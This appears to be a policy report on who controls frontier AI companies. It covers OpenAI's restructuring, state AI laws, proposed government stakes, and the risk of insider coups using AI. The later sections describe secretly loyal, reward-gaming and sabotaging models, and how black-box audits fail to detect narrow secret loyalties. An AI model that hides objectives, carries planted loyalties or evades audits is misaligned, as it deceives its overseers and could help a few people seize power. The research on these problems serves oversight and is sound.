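In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation and its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company's shares but can appoint and remove every director.

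The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's reorganisation because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's non-profit was registered in Delaware and based in California. They agreed not to oppose the reorganisation on the condition that the foundation kept its power over the company's board. Their conditions also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes.

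The memorandum with California preserves a Safety and Security Committee within the foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Day to day, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release.

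A power to halt releases is useful against a company that is rushing to release a model, but much less useful against an insider who wants to keep the strongest model for himself, because he would have no reason to release it.

The foundation is also weak because many of its directors sit on the company's board. Altman was on both boards when the reorganisation took effect. If the foundation wanted to replace the company's directors for failing to supervise him, most of the foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors might also find it hard to resist the prospect of profits.

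The attorneys general anticipated some of this and required the foundation to have at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. They gave the foundation a year to find them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, already met that condition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Two independent directors cannot outvote the rest, but they can ask questions and warn of problems.

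OpenAI could also ask for the conditions to change. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune in June 2026 that he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general because its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price. The attorneys general are elected state officials, and their successors may take a different view of what the company owes the public. Other governments have no part in the agreement.

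### What public law requires

California's SB 53 (the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025) contains the provisions most relevant to insiders. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", and manages risks from using its models internally. It must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

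The act protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Officers and directors receive these reports at least every quarter, but anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. An engineer who saw the chief executive order a secret loyalty built into a model could therefore tell the other directors without alerting him. Of the provisions in these laws, this one is probably the most likely to expose a power grab from within.

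SB 53 was not written to address coups, however, and its definitions leave gaps. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A model that quietly helped its owner win over ministers might do none of these. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so an executive who copied the weights and waited to use them would not trigger the duty.

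New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The deadline would help only if someone in the company had noticed the incident and was willing to report it.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit is a better check than a company's own report because the chief executive does not write the findings. How much an audit could reveal about a power grab will depend on whether auditors examine records of who used the strongest models or only check that the company followed its published procedures.

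The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign in 2025, adds measures against insider threats. The Next Web reported that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine their developers since August 2026. The act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so it might not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

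SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York allows the same for a first violation. Fines of that size would hardly deter a company worth over a trillion dollars. The European maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

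These fines fall mainly on companies. Under the British rules on enrichment technology, by contrast, a person who leaks a secret can go to prison for seven years. An engineer who steals model weights from an employer can also go to prison under American trade secret law, but that law is harder to apply to a chief executive who is authorized to use them.

### Votes, weights and chips

A securities filing is good evidence about votes, because investors rely on it and the people who sign it can face lawsuits or criminal charges for false statements. Anthropic's filing can therefore establish how many founders it takes to control the Class F share. The filing is much weaker evidence about who controls the technology, because securities rules do not require a company to name the people who can copy its model weights.

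The charters and agreements at the other four companies also do not establish how many employees can start a large training run, whether one person can do so alone, whether the chief executive could have the records altered, or whether a trustee or foundation director could inspect those records on demand. A trust that can remove four directors may still be unable to find out who recently used a model.

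Dismissing an executive also does not settle who controls a company's AI. On 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he posted a photograph of himself at the company's office with a guest badge. The board had evidently changed his access to the building, but that would not have affected a copy of the model weights on a server elsewhere, if one had existed.

More is known about who pays for chips. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, probably because he includes other contracts. By either figure, Anthropic depends heavily on equipment that other companies own.

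Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply it with computing power, which gives them a form of control that the table of votes does not show. If Anthropic's managers tried to seize power, a supplier that found out could cut off the chips within minutes, while the trustees would first have to call a meeting. But the supplier might not find out, because cloud companies generally promise not to look at what their customers run, and a training run that builds in a secret loyalty would look much like any other from outside.

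## Government shareholdings in private AI and technology companies

The American government regulates frontier AI companies and buys their products, and in 2026 it began to discuss owning part of them. President Donald Trump was interested in small stakes that would share the companies' profits with the public. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted the government to own half of every large AI company, with the voting rights. A small stake would give the government almost no power over a company's insiders. A large stake might give it that power, but would also make it an owner of technology that its own leaders could misuse.

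### The American proposals

*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been discussing government stakes in AI companies with White House officials for over a year. In April 2026, the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI and could pay its returns to American households. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* first reported the talks on 4 June. Trump confirmed them the next day, telling reporters that the public could become a partner in the companies and would then like AI better. Axios's *Trump* (2026) reports that stakes of 1% to 5% were under discussion.

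Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The choice affects control, because millions of account holders would rarely vote together, whereas a state fund can cast all its votes as a block. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) noted that Trump had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but that none existed by June 2026.

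On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, that stake would have been worth $42.6 billion (Deutscher, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI wanted its rivals to give up similar stakes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

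Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. It would take half the stock of "systemically important" AI companies, which it defines as those earning more than $200 million a year from AI. The definition covers developers of large models, big data centres, the chips inside them and advanced robotics. Sanders's office values the resulting fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year at first.

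Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation-tracking website, lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

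### How many votes a stake would buy

Suppose one special share carries 50.1% of a company's votes, as the founders' share does on most matters at Anthropic, and the other 49.9% are split equally among the ordinary shares.

| State's holding of ordinary shares | Calculation | State's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 49.9% | about 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 49.9% | about 25% |
| 100% | 1.00 × 49.9% | 49.9% |

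A state would not control the company by buying 5%, half or even all of the ordinary shares, because the holder of the special share could still overrule it.

A state that owned half the ordinary shares would still have some protection. Delaware law, which governs most of the large American AI companies, gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would damage its rights. The state could therefore block such a change, but it could not dismiss the chief executive. At OpenAI, a 5% stake would not elect any directors, because the company's foundation chooses them all.

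Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require each company to issue new stock until the fund held half of its equity, "including by class of interest", so the 25% in the example does not apply to it. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, which would halve every existing owner's percentage. A company with one special share would apparently have to issue a second one to the fund, since the bill overrides any charter limit on the number of shares.

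If the two special shares split their class's 50.1% of the votes equally, the fund would have 25.05% from its special share and 24.95% from its ordinary shares, exactly half in total. The founders would keep 25.05%, and all the other shareholders together would have 24.95%. Even if every other shareholder sided with the founders, they could only tie with the fund, and a tied motion normally fails. However, the bill does not specify how to divide the votes of a share that was meant to be unique, so the founders could dispute an equal split.

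Half the votes would often be enough to win, because many small shareholders don't vote. The bill requires the fund's managers to elect as many directors as the fund's shares allow. In a typical American board election, the candidates with the most votes take the seats, so the fund might win every seat if the other owners were divided. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Sanders promises the government "equal representation" on each board, but the bill does not guarantee this, and the fund could end up with more or fewer seats.

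Under the bill, the founders could not dilute the fund's stake afterwards, because the fund would receive a matching share of any new stock. If a company handed over too little stock, its penalty would be calculated as though the fund were entitled to 60%.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. The President would choose its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, and for five years after leaving they could not work for one. They would have to publish their votes every quarter.

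Board seats would be more useful than shareholder votes for catching insiders. A director of a Delaware company has a legal right to inspect its books and records for purposes related to the job. The fund's directors could ask for records of who had used the strongest unreleased model, if they knew to ask and the company kept such records. But the bill does not require companies to keep them, and it does not provide for technical inspectors to examine a model for a secret loyalty.

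The bill would also limit how much one person can run. AI companies would have 90 days to separate from all other businesses, and could not share an officer or director with them. Elon Musk, for instance, could not run both xAI and SpaceX's rocket business, though he could still own shares in both.

The fund's need for income could distract its commissioners from the goals the bill sets for them, such as public safety and workers' welfare. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and the bill does not allow payouts that would force the fund to sell its shares. Many AI companies spend their cash on chips and pay no dividends, so the commissioners would face pressure to make the companies more profitable.

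### Stakes for profit and stakes for control

Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the American government owned stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, and describes these stakes as bids for control. Some of them give the government very little control. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which kinds of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. Existing government holdings suggest that the size of a stake is a poor guide to the answer.

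| State's stake | Can veto | Can appoint | Can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Intel, 9.9% | Almost nothing, since it agreed to vote with the board on most matters | No directors | No special access |
| United States in U.S. Steel, one golden share | Plant closures, a move of headquarters and some other decisions | One director | Whatever that director can see |
| Chinese state funds in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Weibo, 1% | At Weibo, some decisions about content and financing | One of three directors | Whatever that director can see |
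| Gulf and Singaporean funds in American AI companies, small minorities | No publicly known veto | No publicly known directors | Probably financial reports |
| The fund in Sanders's bill, half of each class | Any resolution that needs a majority of all votes | As many directors as its votes can elect | Company records, through its directors |

The US government's stake in Intel was designed to make a profit. In August 2025 the government converted grants to the chipmaker, mostly made under a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, into shares. By July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400%, Axios reported, in a good year for chip companies generally. Taxpayers have profited, but the stake would hardly help the government to restrain an Intel executive who abused his position. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no right to information, and the government promised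 to vote with the board, which gave up the main power that shareholders have over bad managers.

The U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel pays nothing and was designed to give the government control. The company granted it in June 2025 to win approval for its takeover by Nippon Steel of Japan. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration reportedly threatened to use its veto. A veto works well against a plant closure because the company has to announce it, workers object, and closing takes months. An executive could copy an AI model's weights without announcing it, so the government might have no chance to use a veto. Deutscher reported in July that it was unclear whether officials would ask AI companies for a similar share.

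China's special shares are also small, but they come with a board seat. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. State-backed funds took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo, a social media company, and Alibaba, an online retailer. A single director cannot win a vote alone, but can read the board papers and tell officials about a plan before the company carries it out. This might expose a plot by the managers if they put it before the board. It would not restrain the Chinese government, which the director serves and which can already give companies orders through licences and regulators.

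Gulf and Singaporean state funds have bought into American AI companies mainly as investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic. These funds may have influence beyond their votes, because companies that spend so much on computing will need to raise money again. Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged in a leaked 2025 memo that the prospect of later investment could give such funds some soft power. That power could sway an executive who wanted money for the company, but it would do little to stop one who already had the chips and model weights he needed.

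### When the government owns the developer

A government that owned shares in an AI company would also be deciding how strictly to regulate it. At the time of OpenAI's offer, the White House was considering when the company could widely release its most powerful models, and Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that even a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. Officials would therefore have a reason to help the company grow. Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation.

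A more serious objection is that government ownership could make a power grab easier. A president who wanted to use AI to spy on opponents, or to replace soldiers who might disobey him, would need a developer's models, and a developer that the government did not own could refuse to provide them. If the government chose the company's directors, it could replace anyone who refused. Unlike Urenco's owners, it would also have no partner governments to object.

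In 2026, Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million but refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain.

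Amodei refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which would bar the company from defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures because she thought they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate label, issued under another law, while it considered the case. Anthropic could then work with civilian agencies again but was still excluded from defence contracts.

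A second clash followed in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of concerns about their safeguards; it had lifted the controls by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

The dispute partly supports the objection to state ownership. Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite government threats, and it is hard to imagine a board of government appointees doing the same. But the department could still get advanced AI, because OpenAI was willing to supply it. One developer's refusal is a weak check on a government that can choose among several, unless they all refuse.

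The kind of stake would also have mattered. The 5% that OpenAI offered would have added very little to the powers that the government used against Anthropic. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would have added more, because the President could have used its vetoes to block unrelated business until the company gave way. Under Sanders's bill, directors chosen by the commission would have made the decision. They might have supported Amodei on public safety grounds, since the bill protects them from lawsuits for putting public safety ahead of profit.

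The commissioners might also have sided with Hegseth, and the commission would have owned half of OpenAI as well. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete, but that rule might not stop it from dropping the limits on military use at all of them. A president whose party led both houses of Congress would choose commissioners from lists written by his allies. The limit of four members from one party would help, but the lists could include independents who agree with him.

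Supporters of public ownership reply that private refusal depends on a few executives whom nobody elected. The Defense Department similarly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Sanders objects to billionaires deciding the future of AI behind closed doors (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Altman has made a milder version of the point, writing that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

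This reply is strong on insiders. Amodei could hold out against the President because the government did not control the company he ran, and an executive with worse intentions would have the same freedom. On 27 February, two unelected chief executives gave the same department different answers.

But the reply does not show that the government should own the companies. Congress could limit surveillance and autonomous weapons by law without buying shares, and those limits would bind the department whichever company supplied it. In the Anthropic case, much of the protection came from a judge, who could intervene because the government made its demands openly and the company objected in public. If a president and a chief executive made a secret agreement, neither would have a reason to sue.

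## Theory and experiments on insiders who act despite the owners

Coup plotters have always needed helpers, some of whom refuse, leak or resign. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace these helpers, allowing a few people, or even one, to seize a country. Economic theory helps explain why a company's owners might fail to stop such a plot. Recent experiments test whether an auditor could find a secret loyalty in a model, and how readily models help people take power.

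### Three ways AI could replace a plotter's helpers

Soldiers and civil servants have often refused illegal orders, and Forethought treats their reluctance as a crucial check on rulers. AI systems that replaced them could obey one leader without question. A head of state is best placed to arrange this because he already commands the armed forces and can ask for it openly. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson imagines a president who insists, during tension with China, that military robots be under the commander-in-chief's control, as weapons always have been. Critics would object, but the president might win. Davidson is not confident that the arrangement would be illegal, because the framers of the American constitution did not foresee a robot army.

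Shareholders would rarely vote on any of this. The government decides what its army buys, and the supplier's owners may see the order as an ordinary sale. But the government would be acting openly, so the co-owners of an AI project could reserve a veto over military contracts and would know when to use it.

Secret loyalties in AI models suit company leaders better than politicians. A chief executive has no legal right to command an army's weapons, so he would have to hide his control of them. He also has authority over how the company trains its models, which a politician usually lacks. Companies use each generation of models to help build the next, and Forethought fears that a loyalty planted inside a company could spread to later models and eventually to military systems. A leader planning this would not ask shareholders to approve it, because asking would reveal the plan.

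*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against such tampering, compares insiders with hostile states. A state has almost unlimited money but must hack its way in, compromise a supplier or recruit a staff member. An insider already has access to the training systems and data, but only as much as his job gives him. That limit applies much more to an engineer than to a chief executive, who can order others to grant him access.

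Exclusive access to an AI project's strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy is useful to both company leaders and heads of state. The people who run the project could keep these capabilities for themselves, citing security or productivity. Company leaders have the models first, but a head of state could demand access on national security grounds or bring all frontier development under the government. Shareholders might vote on a merger or a formal deal with a government, but they would not vote on which model the chief executive uses.

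| Method | Who is better placed | Would shareholders vote on it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Heads of state | Only if the owners had reserved such decisions |
| Secret loyalty | Company leaders | No |
| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Company leaders at first, and heads of state if they take over development | Perhaps on a deal with a government, but not on an executive's own use |

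Davidson thinks a coup might succeed if only a tenth of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to one plotter, as long as the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The argument draws on a study by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who found that military coups succeed mainly by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the new ruler.

Much of this depends on AI replacing the employees who might object, and that has begun inside the AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. AI led 26% of its research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50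 of them.

People still set the overall direction and decide whether to train or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues mainly worry that the agents could be disloyal to the company, but the figures are also relevant to plots by humans. An engineer carrying out a suspicious order may notice that something is wrong and tell a colleague, whereas an agent might do so only if its developer had trained it to.

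### Objections to the coup report

Arms manufacturers have had plenty of fighter planes and have not used them to take over their own countries. Daniel Filan raised this comparison when he interviewed Davidson, who knew of no counterexample. Davidson replied that a manufacturer needs soldiers to use its weapons, and the army trains those soldiers and teaches them to respect the law. Armies also buy from several companies, which would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one, two or three companies made all the best AI, few people would have to conspire.

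Davidson's reply is persuasive about a future in which both changes have happened. It also means that governments would have some warning, because they would be buying the autonomous weapons. He accepts that a coup by a company is more speculative than a coup by a head of state. Companies have helped arrange coups before, but they were mostly rich American firms operating in very poor countries.

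Another objection is that others can use their own AI to resist. Forethought agrees that rivals with similar capabilities could keep one another in check, but expects capabilities to become concentrated. Training costs are rising, companies use their best models internally for months before release, and a developer whose AI speeds up its research could pull further ahead. In late 2026 several companies are still close competitors, which makes the danger less immediate, but merging them into one jointly owned project would remove that protection.

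The paper concedes that a leader powerful enough to stage a coup could also remove many of the safeguards against one. But it argues that some safeguards, such as terms in a contract with a government, need the other party's agreement to change, and that removing others would alarm colleagues who could resist. It also suggests that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would take power if it were within easy reach but would not spend years dismantling controls.

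In 2025 the authors also thought it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work took so many people. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a later essay, argues that three conditions must hold at once before such a loyalty could cause a catastrophe, including that the plotter can actually train the model to be loyal. A secret loyalty is still possible, but these obstacles give owners time to set up inspections before the technology is good enough to need them.

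The report's advice could be abused. A president who feared a coup by an AI company might put his own allies in charge of the company and call this oversight. To prevent this, Forethought proposes spreading oversight across the legislature, the courts, independent auditors and, ideally, allied governments. Foreign co-owners could help, because a president cannot appoint them.

### Why owners fail to restrain managers

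Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means gave the classic account of weak owners in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American nonfinancial companies, because the shares were spread too widely for any owner or group to have control. A shareholder with 1% of the shares who investigates the managers pays the whole cost and gets 1% of the benefit, so most shareholders don't investigate.

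Three governments with a third each are in a much better position. Each would receive a third of the benefit, could hire experts, and could easily find out what the other two think. Joint ownership by a few states therefore avoids the worst of the problem that Berle and Means described, but the owners still have to learn what the managers are doing and agree among themselves on what they want.

Disagreement among owners gives managers more freedom. Economists use the term common agency for an arrangement in which one agent works for several principals. In *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996), Avinash Dixit argued that when principals want different things, the rewards they offer partly cancel out, leaving the agent with weak incentives overall. Suppose one government wants the director of an AI cluster to earn money, another wants safety research and a third wants military work. Each would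 tolerate some neglect of the others' projects, and the director could tell one owner that any unexplained use of the chips was work for another.

A separate line of theory concerns what ownership means. Because no contract can cover every situation, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), defined ownership as the right to decide how to use an asset whenever the contract leaves the question open. Hart and John Moore built on this in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), where an owner has power over workers because he can shut them out of the asset they need. An engineer cannot enrich uranium without access to an enrichment plant, so he has good reason to do what the plant's owner wants.

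How well this works for an AI cluster depends on which part of it the insider needs. The owners can lock him out of the building and the chips, and he cannot carry thousands of chips away. But if he has already copied the weights, locking him out does not take the model from him. He would need other chips to run it, so the owners keep some power over him as long as chips are scarce and suppliers check their customers. This power is weaker if he is content with the model he has, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

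Nobody can own a project's staff, as OpenAI's board learned in November 2023 when nearly all the employees threatened to leave. As AI does more of the work, more of the project's expertise is held in the model's weights and less in its staff, so an insider who copies the weights takes more of the project's value.

Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that power comes from both ownership and access, meaning the ability to use or work with a critical resource. The director of a jointly owned cluster would have power through access without owning a share.

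### Who pays for an inspection

Suppose that three governments own a cluster and each would lose 30 if the cluster's director misused it. An inspection costs 40 and would prevent the misuse. Together the governments stand to lose 90, so paying for the inspection would leave them 50 better off. But a government that paid for it alone would spend 40 to save itself 30, leaving it 10 worse off.

| Who pays | Loss to each payer | Loss to each non-payer | Total loss |
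|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None pays | 30 | 90 |
| One government | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Two governments | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| All three | About 13.3 | All pay | 40 |

Two of the governments might agree to share the cost, since each would lose 20 instead of 30. The third would then lose nothing, so every government would rather be the third. If they all wait for the others to strike a deal, nobody inspects and each loses 30. Sean Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009), a theoretical study of several legislators supervising one agency, finds the same difficulty. Each overseer would prefer that another did the work when all of them learn what any one of them finds.

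A joint inspectorate with its own budget solves this problem. The founding treaty could require that the 40 come out of the cluster's revenue before the owners receive any profit, or that each owner contribute 13.3. No owner could then save money by waiting, and each would be about 16.7 better off than without an inspection. The contributions would have to be compulsory, because an owner who could withhold its share would be tempted to wait again.

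Whether an inspectorate is worth having depends as much on how well it inspects as on who pays for it. If the inspectors caught only 40% of misuse, they would save the owners 36 and cost 40. The danger need not be likely for inspection to be worth paying for, since the loss of 30 could stand for a 1% chance of losing 3,000.

A dominant owner would not need a joint fund. If losses were proportional to shareholdings, a government with 80% of the cluster, as Russia held in the Angarsk centre in 2010, would stand to lose 72, so it would pay the 40 by itself. The other owners would then depend on that government's inspectors, who might not report misuse that suited it. A small owner's best reason to contribute may be to get inspectors who also answer to the small owners.

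The example assumes that all three owners lose from misuse. If the host government were secretly helping the director, it would vote against any inspection, and under a unanimity rule its vote would be enough to block one. The inspectorate therefore needs a standing right to inspect without asking the owners to agree each time.

Vetoes by themselves would not change the director's behaviour. Suppose he gains 100 if nobody discovers his misuse in time and loses 50 if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is 10%, his expected gain is 90 and his expected loss is 5, for a net gain of 85. Giving each owner a veto, or adding ten more owners with vetoes, doesn't change this figure, because he never asks for their approval. Intelsat's members likewise never voted on their director general's fraud. If inspections raise the chance of discovery to 80%, his expected gain falls to 20 and his expected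 loss rises to 40, so the misuse is no longer worth trying.

A veto would still help against acts that need a formal decision, such as moving the cluster to another country or replacing the inspectors. Punishment also has a limit, because the director loses the 50 only if the owners act while they still can.

### Experiments on finding hidden objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective, and published the results in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. For example, the model might add chocolate to an unsuitable recipe because it had learned that the scoring system favoured this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or its training.

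Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer would. A government that owned a third of an AI company but had only a customer's access would be in the same position. But four teams and one model are a very small sample, and the objective did not serve any particular person or group.

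Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made small models that favoured one politician in narrow circumstances, then questioned them in several ways without examining their internal workings. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it. They also failed when they knew the circumstances in which it appeared but not whom it served.

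Knowing the politician's name helped somewhat. The best result was about 5 revealing answers out of 30, enough to alert a careful auditor. With other versions of the model, most methods still produced no revealing answers. Co-owners of an AI project could list people to test for, starting with the director and the leaders of the host state, but a clean result would not prove much.

Audits can also find signs of a secret loyalty in models that were never trained to have one. When auditors knew everything about the loyalty they were trying to confirm, one small model without that training produced loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of the audits. Auditors would need to run the same test on comparable models before accusing anybody. A false accusation could do serious damage among co-owners who already distrust one another.

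Checking the training data worked much better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data, and it identified suspect examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though less precisely as they became rarer. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a research paper that Davidson helped to write, cautions that reading the data is not enough, because harmless-looking data can also influence a model's behaviour. Even so, an inspector with the data would have a much better chance than one who could only talk to the model.

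*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator could make up to ten guesses about what each model was hiding. It succeeded about 37% of the time through ordinary conversation. The best tools, which generated a wide variety of test messages, raised the average above 50%. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in nearly every answer, but secret loyalty often did not appear in ordinary conversation.

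Tools that examine a model's internal workings had mixed results. On one group of models that quietly opposed AI regulation, the best tool raised the success rate from 0% to 88%, but on average across all the models, these tools did worse than varied questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the automated investigator sometimes ignored or misread good evidence that a tool had turned up. These results suggest that access to the weights is of limited use to auditors who lack the skill to interpret them, and that the training data may have contributed much of the three teams' success in 2025.

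An audit that caught models Anthropic had trained to sabotage its own work depended on human judgment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed three saboteurs with two normal models. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher read the reports and some of the most suspicious transcripts, and within two hours he had classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence about each saboteur.

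The automated agent's overall scores and reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged the others' sabotage in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of them. Owners who receive only a summary of an audit could miss a plot in the same way, even if whoever wrote the summary was honest.

This was an easy test in some respects, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, the auditor worked for Anthropic, and nobody senior was trying to obstruct him. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a company can catch a crude saboteur among its models, but they did not test whether its auditor could catch a chief executive, or would report one.

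Audits of real models are harder. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents published after August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of severe misalignment, meaning behaviour contrary to its developers' intentions. It has since added tests for that behaviour. The developer has the weights, the training data and expert staff, so an outside inspectorate with the same access should expect to miss things too.

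One publicly known case slightly resembles a loyalty. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify its maker. There is no evidence that anyone planted this behavior. Users could see the searches, which made the case much easier to catch than a loyalty that someone had tried to hide.

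### Whether models help with power grabs

A model could also restrain insiders by refusing to help them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce another party's power, and 23.6% of requests to transfer another party's power to the user. Every model refused the first kind least often and the third kind most often, although average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models.

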